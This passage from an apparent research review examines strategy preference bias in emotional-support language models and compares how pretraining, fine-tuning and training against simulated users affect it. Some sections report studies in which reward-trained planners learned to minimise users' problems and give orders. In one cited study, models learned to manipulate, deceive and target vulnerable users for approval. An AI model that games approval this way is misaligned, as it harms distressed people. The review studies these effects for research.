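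Support strategies aren't facts in this sense. A model that always reassures would get the label "highly known" wherever the human reassured and "unknown" everywhere else, even if it could identify when a question would help. The categories can't explain the bias because they partly describe it.

Zhou and colleagues did not test where the bias begins. They started from the "Instruct" versions of Qwen and Llama, which the developers had already trained to follow instructions and match people's preferences. Any bias in those models could have come from either stage.

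Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared the two versions directly on a different task. They told models to choose between options in stated proportions, such as 70% and 30%, and measured how far 200 answers were from the target, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. For the same Llama and Qwen models that Zhou and colleagues used, the average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 and from 0.20 to 0.54 between the pretrained version and the Instruct version. With OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, it rose step by step:

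| Stage of OLMo-2 | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

A version of Qwen trained on trillions more words and lines of code, but not on instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original. Additional training alone was therefore not the cause.

Jang and colleagues also found that GPT-4o could state probabilities much more accurately than it could follow them. Its error was 0.03 when it listed the probabilities in a single answer, but 0.43 or more with every prompt when it had to pick one option at a time. A supporter model might similarly be able to describe how often people ask questions and still almost never ask one.

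The comparison is limited because nobody gives a supporter model the right proportions, and because a model that answers one prompt the same way every time may still vary its strategies between conversations, which is what $B$ measures. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a narrow set of choices must come from pretraining. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists several other proposed causes of such narrowing after preference training, including a bias towards typical answers in the preference data.

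The best evidence for Zhou and colleagues' view comes from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. The patterns of bias grouped more closely by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two shared datasets gave the same result.

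Fine-tuning still greatly changed individual biases. On one test of whether a believable conclusion sways a model's logic, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues think pretraining creates a tendency that fine-tuning then reveals or changes. They swapped only instruction data and did not test preference training, in which raters might reward a model for sounding reassuring.

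Both findings could apply to support strategies. Pretraining may determine which strategies a model prefers, and later training may strengthen that preference. Running the same kind of swap and scoring it with $B$ on ESConv would help test this, as would comparing Qwen and Llama before and after instruction training. Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the answer, because it only requires knowing where the model and the human agree.

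### How much of the guidance comes from outside

Kang and colleagues' case for outside guidance depends on that guidance supplying information the model could not have produced itself. These later methods meet that condition to different degrees.

| Method | Source of the better choice | Source of the alternatives | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO | ChatGPT's seed dialogues and GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
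| DecoupledESC | Human supporters in ESConv | The fine-tuned model itself | A language model shown psychologists' examples |
| Zhou and colleagues' reward | Human labels in ESConv, ChatGPT's in ExTES | The model itself | Agreement with the label |

CSO's signal still comes from a language model, though not from Llama, Qwen or Gemma. If GPT-4o-mini is biased towards validation, it can write validating replies, play a help-seeker who welcomes them and then score them highly. People shaped the process mainly through the prompts. For example, the psychologist's prompt forbids using the same strategy twice in a row and warns against always choosing collaborative planning. Some of the variety in ESC-Pro may therefore come from these two instructions, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the search without them.

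Zhou and colleagues present their method as needing no additional data, unlike CSO. The model does generate the replies itself, but $c$ depends on the human label for every turn and also determines which turns get a reward for variety. In their ablation, the accuracy part of the reward helped consistently, while entropy alone, which the model can supply without labels, gave unstable results and sometimes made things worse.

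DecoupledESC is arguably the most human-guided of the three, because people wrote every preferred reply. It also had the lowest bias score, but the scores are not directly comparable because the test sets differ.

Newer projects still rely heavily on models as judges. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) describes 3,667 pairs that GPT-5-chat evaluated from the viewpoints of a client, a counsellor and an independent judge. Because the same model took all three viewpoints, the evaluations may all reflect its preferences.

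*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more independent signal. Real people talked with the dialogue models, and three annotators judged each of about 2,800 pairs of replies without knowing which model had written which. However, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote all the replies, so when both replies in a pair offer reassurance, the annotators can pick the better one but cannot show that they would have preferred a question.

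## The case that guidance learned from simulated users adds bias

A strategy planner can practise on a simulated user thousands of times without putting a distressed person at risk. But it learns what works on a language model, which may accept a reply that a person would reject. Huang and colleagues tested whether this makes strategy choices more lopsided. They ran four planners (PPDPP, TRIP, GDP-Zero and DPDP) on emotional support, price negotiation and charity persuasion, using GPT-4.1, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen-32B.

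### How the four planners choose a strategy

In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built PPDPP from RoBERTa. They first trained it to predict the human supporters' strategies in ESConv, then trained it further in simulated conversations. PPDPP picks a strategy, ChatGPT writes a one-sentence reply that follows it, and a second copy of ChatGPT answers as the help-seeker. A third copy judges whether the help-seeker feels worse (scored −1), the same (−0.5) or better (0.5), or whether the problem is solved (1).

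The judge answers ten times, and the program averages the scores. If the average $v$ reaches about 0.5, the conversation ends in success and PPDPP receives $v$ as its reward. Otherwise PPDPP loses 0.1 and the conversation continues, for up to eight turns. Leaving out a very slight discount, a success on turn $T$ earns a total of

$$R = v - 0.1\,(T - 1)$$

Suppose that reassurance on the first turn gets eight verdicts of "better" and two of "solved", so the average and the total are both 0.6. If PPDPP asks two questions first and then gets the same verdicts, its total is 0.4. Asking the questions increases the total only if it raises the final score by more than 0.2, and the conversation may end before anyone finds out what is wrong.

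On 130 test conversations with simulated help-seekers, PPDPP succeeded in 110 and plain ChatGPT in 100. A version that learned only from the human labels succeeded in 95, while one that learned only from practice succeeded in 109. Choosing strategies as people do therefore did little to improve success with the simulated help-seekers and the judge, so practice did not reward keeping that pattern.

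TRIP, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Strength Lies in Differences!*, also uses reinforcement learning. A language model predicts what the user wants and will do next, and a small planner uses these predictions to pick a strategy. TRIP trains with 40 simulated users with different personalities. Its designers built it for negotiation and persuasion, where the user resists, not for emotional support.

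*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) introduces GDP-Zero, a planning method that needs no training. One language model proposes strategies, writes possible replies, plays the user and estimates how well each conversation is going. GDP-Zero then uses the strategy the search tried most often. Because the model isn't trained on these simulations, errors in the simulated user can affect the current reply but leave no lasting preference in the model's parameters. Yu and colleagues tested GDP-Zero only on persuasion, partly because participants in an ESConv test would have had to pretend to need support.

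*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in DPDP. A small trained planner picks the strategy when its first choice is clearly more probable than its second, and a tree search takes over when the two are close. The planner learns first from human conversations scored by ChatGPT, then from searches through simulated ones. When DPDP searched at every turn, it succeeded in 129 of the 130 ESConv tests, in an average of 2.13 turns. He, Liao and colleagues call such short conversations "clearly unrealistic" and say that the judge ended them too early and that the same errors affect the rewards during training.

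### Practice raised the bias and search lowered it

Huang and colleagues compared the planners with plain prompting, in which the model simply names the best strategy. They also tried a "reason first" prompt, called ProCoT, in which the model summarises the help-seeker's emotional state and progress before choosing. These are the results for emotional support, with $B$ for bias and $E$ for entropy, where a higher $E$ means more varied choices:

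| Method | GPT-4.1 $B$ | GPT-4.1 $E$ | LLaMA $B$ | LLaMA $E$ | Qwen $B$ | Qwen $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.54 | 1.85 | 0.73 | 2.13 |
| Reason first | 1.38 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 2.69 | 1.68 | 3.26 |
| PPDPP | 1.61 | 1.28 | 1.95 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| TRIP | 1.80 | 1.20 | 2.16 | 0.87 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.20 | 0.61 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 1.87 |
| DPDP | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.65 | 0.55 | 1.89 |

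PPDPP and TRIP raised $B$ on all three models, although PPDPP's increase on Qwen was small. GDP-Zero and DPDP lowered it on all three. Having the model reason first made almost no difference on GPT-4.1 and LLaMA but more than doubled $B$ on Qwen. Kang and colleagues had also found that reasoning about the help-seeker's emotions raised $B$.

Huang and colleagues suggest that training stores a narrow preference in a planner's parameters, while a search evaluates the alternatives afresh each time. But DPDP also contains a trained planner, and search doesn't prevent bias in general. In price negotiation, GDP-Zero and DPDP both raised $B$ on every model. With LLaMA, GDP-Zero raised it from 1.21 to 2.32.

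The planners also made strategy choices less varied in emotional support, where all four had lower entropy than plain prompting on every model. With GPT-4.1, GDP-Zero's entropy was 0.61, less than half that of plain prompting and equivalent to using one strategy in 85% of turns and a second in the rest.

That figure also seems inconsistent with GDP-Zero's $B$ of 1.20. A planner that reassured in 85% of turns and made suggestions in the others, whatever the conversation, would have a $B$ of about 2.2 by ESConv's labels. Huang and colleagues say that $B$ compares the planner's choices with "contextually appropriate" ones, but don't explain who decided what was appropriate. Qwen's entropy of 3.26 is also odd, since the maximum for eight strategies is 3 bits. The table is therefore better evidence of the direction of each change than of its size, and its $B$ scores may not be comparable with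 those in other papers.

Huang and colleagues do not break these scores down by strategy, but other papers include human comparisons of planners. He and colleagues' annotators found that DPDP's trained planner tended to give advice, while PPDPP tended to express empathy. *Simulating Before Planning* reports that TRIP often offered suggestions too soon, before the help-seeker had calmed down. Training with simulated users may therefore shift a model from giving too much reassurance to giving too much advice.

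### Tracing the effect to the simulated user

A planner's practice involves three language models, which play the supporter, the help-seeker and the judge. To find out which one matters most, Huang and colleagues assigned GPT-4.1, LLaMA and Qwen to these roles in all 27 possible combinations, for each planner and task. They then compared how often each strategy appeared in pairs of runs. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of proportions, the convergence score is

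$$C = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P, Q)$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A score of 1 means that the proportions are identical, and 0 means that the two runs had no strategy in common. For example, if one run uses reassurance in 97% of turns and suggestions in 3%, and the other does the reverse, the score is about 0.2.

In emotional support, changing the model that played the help-seeker gave scores of 0.1 to 0.3, where a lower score means the change had a larger effect. Changing the supporter typically gave 0.5 to 0.7, and changing the judge gave about 0.8. Huang and colleagues conclude that the simulated user is the main source of the bias. They also write that the choice of judge matters a great deal in emotional support, which doesn't fit the high score for changing the judge.

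The judge's small effect makes sense in a system like PPDPP. The judge rates how the help-seeker feels based on their messages, so if the simulated user answers every reassurance with thanks, most judges will probably score that as an improvement.

However, the convergence score measures whether a planner's favourite strategies change, not whether its choices become narrower. A planner could use two strategies equally with one simulated user and a different two with another, and the score would be 0 although both runs were equally varied. Different simulated users also produce different conversations. If the user simulated by LLaMA asks for advice and the one simulated by GPT-4.1 talks about feelings, a good supporter should respond to them differently. Huang and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would train the same planner once with people and once with simulated users and compare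 the two $B$ scores.

Deng and colleagues checked their simulated users before relying on them. In conversations of several turns, two annotators found ChatGPT's messages more natural than the human ones in 36% of comparisons and less natural in 18%. But the annotators judged whether the messages were fluent and fitted the role, and a fluent message can still show a reaction that few people would have.

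Later comparisons with people suggest that simulated users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks done with an AI agent. The simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback, and more capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. In *PRISM-X* (2026), language models gave more sycophantic replies to simulated users than to real users, partly because the simulated users talked differently from people.

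*Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) examines simulated help-seekers. Real help-seekers are often unsure what their problem is, whereas some simulators describe it in long, well-organised explanations. A planner trained with such a simulator has less to gain from asking questions.

### Giving simulated users different personalities

A single simulated user might reward only a few strategies, so an obvious remedy is to add more kinds of user. Huang and colleagues wrote profiles based on the Big Five personality traits and on styles of decision-making, as TRIP's designers had done. The table shows $B$ in emotional support without and with these personas:

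| Planner | GPT-4.1 without | GPT-4.1 with | LLaMA without | LLaMA with | Qwen without | Qwen with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPDPP | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.95 | 2.03 | 0.80 | 1.47 |
| TRIP | 1.57 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.20 | 2.17 | 1.42 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| DPDP | 1.32 | 1.76 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

TRIP's bias scores in the earlier table were measured with personas. Without personas, its scores are lower but still above those of plain prompting, so personas explain only part of its bias.

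$B$ rose in all 12 cases, by an average of 0.30, but Huang and colleagues' test found no significant difference between planners with and without personas. If rises and falls were equally likely, all 12 cases would rise by chance once in 4,096 tries. That calculation overstates the evidence because the cases share models and personas, so they are not independent. Personas probably don't reduce the bias, but it is uncertain how much they increase it.

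Huang and colleagues think personas make simulated users more predictable, and that training can exploit this. For instance, a user described as emotional may always respond well to emotional appeals. As evidence, they cite a rise of 0.97 for PPDPP, but their table lists that rise under GDP-Zero, which has no training.

Personas also removed most of the advantage of search. With personas, GDP-Zero and DPDP beat plain prompting in only one of six cases, DPDP with LLaMA. The comparison is slightly unfair because Huang and colleagues report plain prompting only without personas.

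Personas have had better results elsewhere. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. On a benchmark of real requests, the copy trained with personas beat the untrained model in 61.3% of comparisons, and the copy trained with the simplest simulated user did so in 55.4%. Most of that gain may not come from the personas, because the copy trained with personas won only 51.0% of comparisons against one whose simulated user had no persona but opened with a real person's message.

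The two studies also measured different things. Suh and colleagues measured answer quality, which can improve even when a model relies on fewer strategies.

### The drift towards minimising and directing

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added unsuitable strategies to the planners' options. For emotional support these were minimising the problem, interrupting, confronting the help-seeker and telling them what to do. Two planners then trained for ten rounds, with GPT-4.1 in the simulated roles.

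Over the ten rounds, the planners chose unsuitable strategies more and more often. Planners that minimised problems or gave orders also tended to succeed more often than those that used only suitable strategies. Success meant that the simulated help-seeker felt better or the problem was solved by the end of the conversation. A person told that a bereavement isn't so bad might stop talking, but if a simulated user agrees and feels better, the planner can learn to repeat that response.

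Huang and colleagues give an example from price negotiation. A buyer criticises a sofa set and makes threats to get it cheaply, and the simulated seller keeps lowering the price until it accepts the buyer's final offer. Huang and colleagues attribute the seller's compliance to the way GPT models are trained to cooperate.

The experiment shows what the reward favours when harmful options are available. It does not show that ordinary planners minimise users' problems, since the usual eight strategies don't include minimising. Developers can leave a strategy off the list, but the same reward could still favour a permitted strategy for the wrong reason. Some of the rewarded replies may also have been gentler than their labels, because in a check on 100 samples, about 81% of the emotional support replies followed the unsuitable strategy assigned to them.

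Human ratings give less cause for concern about a planner that uses a simulated user only for search. In a study by Yu and colleagues, crowdworkers who chatted with persuasion systems rated GDP-Zero, one such planner, less manipulative than plain ChatGPT, at 2.29 against 2.96 on a five-point scale. However, the groups were small, with 40 ratings for GDP-Zero and 35 for ChatGPT, and the task was charity persuasion rather than emotional support.

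### What the contrast with human labels isolates

Kang and colleagues' planner, trained on balanced human labels, reached a $B$ of 0.36, while PPDPP scored between 0.80 and 1.95. Both are separate planners, so using a separate planner does not by itself produce the bias. The main difference is that PPDPP also learned from simulated reactions.

The contrast doesn't fully isolate the effect of the simulated user, because Kang and colleagues also balanced the strategies in their training data, used a larger planner and may have calculated $B$ against a different standard. Comparing PPDPP's scores before and after practice would isolate it better, but Huang and colleagues report only the score after practice.

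Reinforcement learning by itself does not have to increase the bias. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded agreement with human labels, $B$ fell slightly on ESConv. It fell further when they added a reward based on the model's confidence, adjusted to how well the model already knew which strategy to use. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised the share of replies that combined several strategies from 7.05% to 12.50%, though this share does not measure $B$.

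Simulated conversations don't always narrow the range of strategies a model uses either. The model that Zou and colleagues trained on searches through role-played dialogues kept using all eight strategies, perhaps because their method is designed to choose each strategy in proportion to its reward. PPDPP's training, by contrast, keeps favouring whichever strategy brings the highest reward. A simulated user is therefore most likely to cause bias when its reactions are unrealistic and the training method does nothing to preserve variety.

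### Better simulated users and better rewards

One remedy is to make the simulated user more like a person. Suh and colleagues prompted models to play users and also fine-tuned one on messages people sent to ChatGPT. They asked 283 people to work on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing model won 50.6%, no better than chance.

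The second assistant had overfitted to the simulated user it trained with. The judges scored it 88.5 out of 100 with that user but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with its own simulated user and 88.7 with the other. Training with a larger role-playing model didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but training with a larger fine-tuned simulator did. These were writing tasks, so they don't show whether a realistic help-seeker would lower $B$, but the results are a reason to test a planner with a simulated user other than the one it trained with.

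*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) also proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. It warns that if the simulator agrees too readily, the supporter can earn approval without helping the user.

Feedback from real users would remove the gap between simulated and human reactions, but people can approve of replies that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real feedback could create the same incentive, and people in distress may be especially vulnerable.

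Other researchers change what the reward measures. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* argues against using the same criteria throughout a conversation, because someone may need reassurance first, understanding later and practical advice at the end. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) balances emotional and cognitive goals as the user's needs change. Under either approach, a planner that only reassures should receive less reward once the help-seeker needs something else.

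A reward can also discourage repetition directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PEER* that reinforcement learning can make a supporter's replies more repetitive, so they reduced the reward for redundant replies. Huang and colleagues propose penalising planners that rely on too few strategies, and training simulated users to resist them, but they tested neither idea.

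## Whether ordinary fine-tuning lowers or raises the bias

Researchers disagree about how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on labelled conversations affects strategy preference bias. Kang and colleagues found that it more than halved $B$ for LLaMA2-7B. Zhao and colleagues write that SFT increases the bias, as do Zhou and colleagues in almost the same words, and Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuned models still strongly prefer certain strategies. The last three groups use SFT as the baseline their own method has to beat.

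Their numbers agree better than their descriptions:

| Source | Model | Data | $B$ before | $B$ after SFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | ESConv | 0.77 | 0.36 | 13.73 | 21.48 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ESConv | 2.17 | 0.31 | 8.06 | 20.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | ESConv | 1.03 | 0.26 | 14.09 | 19.97 |
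| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ESConv | 2.22 | 1.79 | 8.13 | 22.10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | ESConv | 2.34 | 1.30 | 7.59 | 21.79 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ExTES, 16 strategies | 3.87 | 1.06 | 13.57 | 40.48 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | ExTES, 16 strategies | 3.85 | 0.83 | 6.84 | 41.34 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | ExTES, merged to 8 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 29.79 | 30.28 |
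| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ExTES, merged to 8 | 2.47 | 2.34 | 19.84 | 21.73 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 2-9B | ExTES, merged to 8 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 31.31 | 32.52 |

The bias $B$ fell in nine of the ten cases, and accuracy rose in all ten. The rows for Zhao and colleagues show full fine-tuning. With LoRA, $B$ again rose to 2.65 for Llama, rose to 1.55 for Gemma and barely changed for Qwen, to 2.45. Every increase in $B$ comes from their paper.

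The differences in the final $B$ scores are harder to explain. The five models trained on ESConv all have an accuracy between 19.97 and 22.10, but their $B$ ranges from 0.26 to 1.79.

### What the researchers compared SFT with

In Zhou and colleagues' ESConv experiments, SFT lowered the bias $B$ for both Qwen and Llama compared with plain prompting, but raised it compared with prompts containing two examples. $B$ was 1.19 for Qwen and 0.81 for Llama with the two-example prompts, and 1.79 and 1.30 after SFT. On ExTES, SFT did not raise $B$ relative to either baseline, because $B$ was still above 3.8 with two examples.

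Even on ESConv, comparing SFT with two-example prompting makes SFT look worse than it is. With two examples, the models' accuracy was only 12.41 and 12.61, about the same as guessing. Llama's results look much like those of a program that picks all eight strategies equally often, which would have a $B$ of 0.91 and an accuracy of 11.9 on the same test set. After SFT, the models' choices were more lopsided but matched the human's far more often.

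The baseline doesn't fully explain the conflict, though. Kang and colleagues also got their starting score of 0.77 from a prompt with two examples, and Zhou and colleagues used the same test set. So two groups ran nearly the same comparison on the same turns, but SFT lowered $B$ in one paper and raised it in the other.

Zhang and colleagues' remark about strong preferences is hard to reconcile with their own results. SFT reduced $B$ by 86% for Qwen and 75% for Llama. The remaining bias was much lower than in any model that Zhou and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues trained.

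### One model, three starting scores

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1-8B has a $B$ of 2.34, 1.03 or 1.18, depending on the paper. All three groups used the same Instruct version, so the differences must come from the prompt, the test set or how they ran and scored the model.

The prompt can explain a difference this large. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, adding two examples to the prompt lowered Llama's $B$ by 1.53, while SFT lowered it by 1.04. When Zhang and colleagues asked Llama for a strategy without a reply, its $B$ rose by more than half.

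The test set probably matters too, but it can't affect every model equally. Qwen's starting scores in the same three papers are fairly consistent, at 2.22, 2.17 and 2.47. If the choice of test set more than doubled Llama's score, its effect must depend on how each model responds.

Invalid answers might also contribute. Kang and colleagues gave open models two examples because these models often named a strategy that wasn't on the list. Zhou and colleagues' plain prompt had no examples, so Llama may have made the same mistake there. Its score would then depend on how their program counted such answers. They don't describe this, so this explanation is a guess.

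The starting score depends heavily on the prompt, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of what SFT achieved. Llama's $B$ fell by 1.04 in Zhou and colleagues' experiments and by 0.77 in Zhang and colleagues', but it ended five times higher in Zhou and colleagues'. The final scores are more informative and depend less on the prompt. With Zhang and colleagues' two ways of prompting, Llama scored 0.26 and 0.23 after SFT, and Qwen scored 0.31 and 0.27.

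### Balanced training data

Kang and colleagues balanced the strategies in their planners' training data, but they don't say whether they also balanced the data for the LLaMA2-7B model in the table, which writes the replies as well as choosing the strategies. Its scores are almost identical to those of the LLaMA2-7B planner, which suggests that the two had similar training data but doesn't prove it.

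Balancing the training data isn't necessary for a low $B$. Zhang and colleagues trained on 14,763 messages with the usual ESConv mix, in which questions make up 20.7% and restatements 5.8%, and their models had a lower $B$ than Kang and colleagues' models.

Whether the mix of strategies in the training data matches the mix in the test data may matter more. The two matched in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where "others" makes up 18.0% of the training labels and 18.6% of the labels in the four test samples they examined. Zhou and colleagues trained on the standard ESConv training set, which has about the same share of "others", but tested on Kang and colleagues' set, where "others" makes up only about 49 of 1,889 turns (2.6%).

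A model can learn the right habits for ESConv and look badly biased on that test set. Imagine a program that ignores the conversation and picks each strategy as often as it appeared in training. It would wrongly choose "others" in about 330 turns and miss it in about 40. For a guesser like this, the strength of a strategy in the Bradley-Terry model is proportional to

$$p_i \propto \frac{f_i}{g_i}$$

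where $f_i$ is the strategy's share of the training labels and $g_i$ its share of the test labels. The table shows what the formula gives for two training mixes, using the label shares that Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues report.

| Training mix | $B$ on a test set with the usual ESConv mix | $B$ on the test set with few "others" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ESConv mix | 0 | 1.28 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.91 |

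The guesser trained on the usual mix scores 1.28 on the test set that Zhou and colleagues used, close to the 1.30 of their fine-tuned Llama. The match is partly luck, because the fine-tuned model, unlike the guesser, reads the conversation. People exchange pleasantries mostly at the start and end of a chat, so a model should be able to tell that "others" is unlikely in the middle. But the calculation shows that a mismatch in one minor label is large enough to produce most of the gap between the two papers, and that balancing helps on one test set and hurts on the other.

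The mismatch can't be the only cause. Qwen scored 1.79 after SFT, well above the guesser. Wan and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on ESConv and got a $B$ of 0.83, about three times what Zhang and colleagues found for a similar model.

If the "others" label is responsible, recalculating Zhou and colleagues' scores without it should lower them sharply. Leaving it out lowers the guesser's $B$ from 1.28 to 0.43. Zhou and colleagues don't give the strengths of individual strategies, so readers can't do this simple check from the paper.

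The overlap between their training and test conversations is a less likely explanation, because a model that has memorised a turn will usually choose correctly, and correct choices don't count towards $B$.

### Size of the training set, length of training and temperature

The number of training conversations doesn't explain the differences on ESConv. Kang and colleagues trained each model on fewer than 870 conversations, taken from two thirds of the dataset, and Zhang and colleagues used 1,040. The whole dataset has 1,300, so Zhou and colleagues can't have used many more than Zhang and colleagues did.

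In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, training on less data went with less bias. Training only on the turns that the original model sometimes got right lowered $B$, even when the researchers simply asked the model which turns those were. That cruder selection gave a $B$ of 1.35 for Qwen and 1.27 for Llama, although the difference for Llama is tiny. Selecting turns changes both the mix of strategies and the amount of data, so these results fit the idea that the mix matters but can't separate its effect from that of the amount of data.

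Length of training is a more plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Kang and colleagues trained for five epochs, Zhang and colleagues for three and Zhou and colleagues for two, and the models trained for the fewest epochs had the highest $B$. But if Zhou and colleagues had stopped too early, we would expect their models to be less accurate than the others, and they were at least as accurate. The three groups also trained different numbers of parameters at different speeds.

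Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, may also explain some of the gap. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives questions a probability of 30% and each of the other seven strategies 10%. At a temperature of 0, it always asks a question. At 0.7, it does so 41% of the time. The same model can therefore look extremely or only mildly biased, depending on the temperature. Kang et al. used 0.7. Zhang et al. and Zhou et al. list their training settings but not their test temperature, so we can't tell from the papers how much of the gap temperature explains.

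### Why Llama rose to the maximum

Zhao and colleagues' results differ in two ways. SFT hardly changed accuracy, and it sent Llama's $B$ to 2.65, the ceiling for eight strategies.

An accuracy of 30.28 is too high for a model that used the same strategy in every turn, so most likely one strategy never lost a comparison. If Llama had missed some rare strategy only once before training and never afterward, that one change could have raised $B$ to its maximum. The increase from 1.18 is therefore weak evidence that Llama's choices became much more lopsided, and no other fully fine-tuned model showed an increase.

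The way Zhao and colleagues merged the strategies may have made this more likely. They put four of the ExTES strategies under emotional validation and four under collaborative planning, but left five unmerged, including "avoid judgment and criticism" and "reframe negative thoughts". Merging enlarges some categories while the others stay small, and $B$ is least stable when a category is small. Without the strengths for each strategy, this too is a guess.

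There is better evidence that the training was too light to change the models much. Zhou and colleagues also fully fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on ExTES, so their settings make a useful comparison:

| Setting | Zhao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training conversations | At most 423 | About 8,900 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.00001 |
| Change in Llama's accuracy | 29.79 to 30.28 | 6.84 to 41.34 |
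| Change in Qwen's accuracy | 19.84 to 21.73 | 13.57 to 40.48 |

Zhao and colleagues used about a twentieth of the data and a twentieth of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Such a short run with such small updates would probably not remove a bias the model already had. They trained both Llama and Qwen for three passes with their own method, which uses comparisons, so part of its advantage over SFT may come from more training.

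The same comparison shows that training on synthetic data doesn't always raise the bias. $B$ fell from almost 3.9 to about 1 when Zhou and colleagues trained on ExTES, whose conversations were written by ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues trained on conversations that GPT-4o-mini had extended, however, and those may be worse. The number of strategies doesn't determine whether the bias rises or falls either, since $B$ fell with sixteen strategies and both rose and fell with eight. It does affect the maximum value of $B$, so 1.06 on ExTES is about 27% of the maximum, while 1.79 on ESConv is 68%.

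A more plausible effect of synthetic data is that its labels are easier to predict. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned models were nearly twice as accurate on ExTES as on ESConv, even though ExTES has twice as many strategies. *Steering the Compass* (2026), which applies the same Bradley-Terry score to strategies from cognitive behavioural therapy, reports a larger gap, between models on one dataset. Four models with seven or eight billion parameters predicted the counsellor's strategy correctly about 81% of the time, and none fell below 70% on any strategy. Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, managed 40.2% overall and ranged from 0% to 77.8% on individual strategies. Presumably the small models had trained on that dataset and the large one had not. A model that is right four times in five will use each strategy about as often as it appears in the data, even if its few mistakes all favour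 the same strategy.

### An experiment that would decide it

The published results can't separate the effect of the training data's balance from the effect of its source, because the papers also differ in test set, prompt and training settings. A direct test would fine-tune one model and vary only the balance and source of the data. Llama 3.1-8B is the obvious choice because its results conflict the most.

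The experiment needs four training sets:

| | Usual ESConv mix | Equal numbers of each strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | ESConv conversations | ESConv conversations |
| Written by a model | New conversations about the same problems | New conversations about the same problems |

The model-written conversations should use ESConv's eight strategies and begin from the same help-seeker surveys, so that the labels and topics match. Their unbalanced version should also copy ESConv's mix of strategies. If the model chose its own mix, it would probably overuse reassurance, and any difference in results could then come from either who wrote the data or how often each strategy appears.

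All four sets also have to be the same size. Restatement is the rarest strategy in Zhang and colleagues' training data, with 857 messages, so a balanced set without repeats can have at most 6,856 messages. The unbalanced sets should be cut to that number. Every model should have the same learning rate, number of training passes, temperature and prompt, which asks for a strategy before the reply.

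The test set should consist of ESConv conversations that no model has trained on, with their usual mix of strategies. Researchers should publish the full table comparing the strategies each model chose with those the human used. Readers could then calculate $B$ with and without "others", and add Newman's imaginary wins and losses to keep one rare label from pushing the score to its maximum. Researchers should also repeat each training run several times, because small differences in $B$ can be noise.

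If $B$ stays low because the training mix matches the test mix, the models trained on the usual mix should have the lowest $B$, whoever wrote their data. If model-written conversations cause the bias, both models trained on them should have a higher $B$ than their counterparts trained on human-written ones. If all four models have about the same $B$, the next runs should vary the temperature and the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues have published their code and data, so a group with a few graphics cards could start from there.

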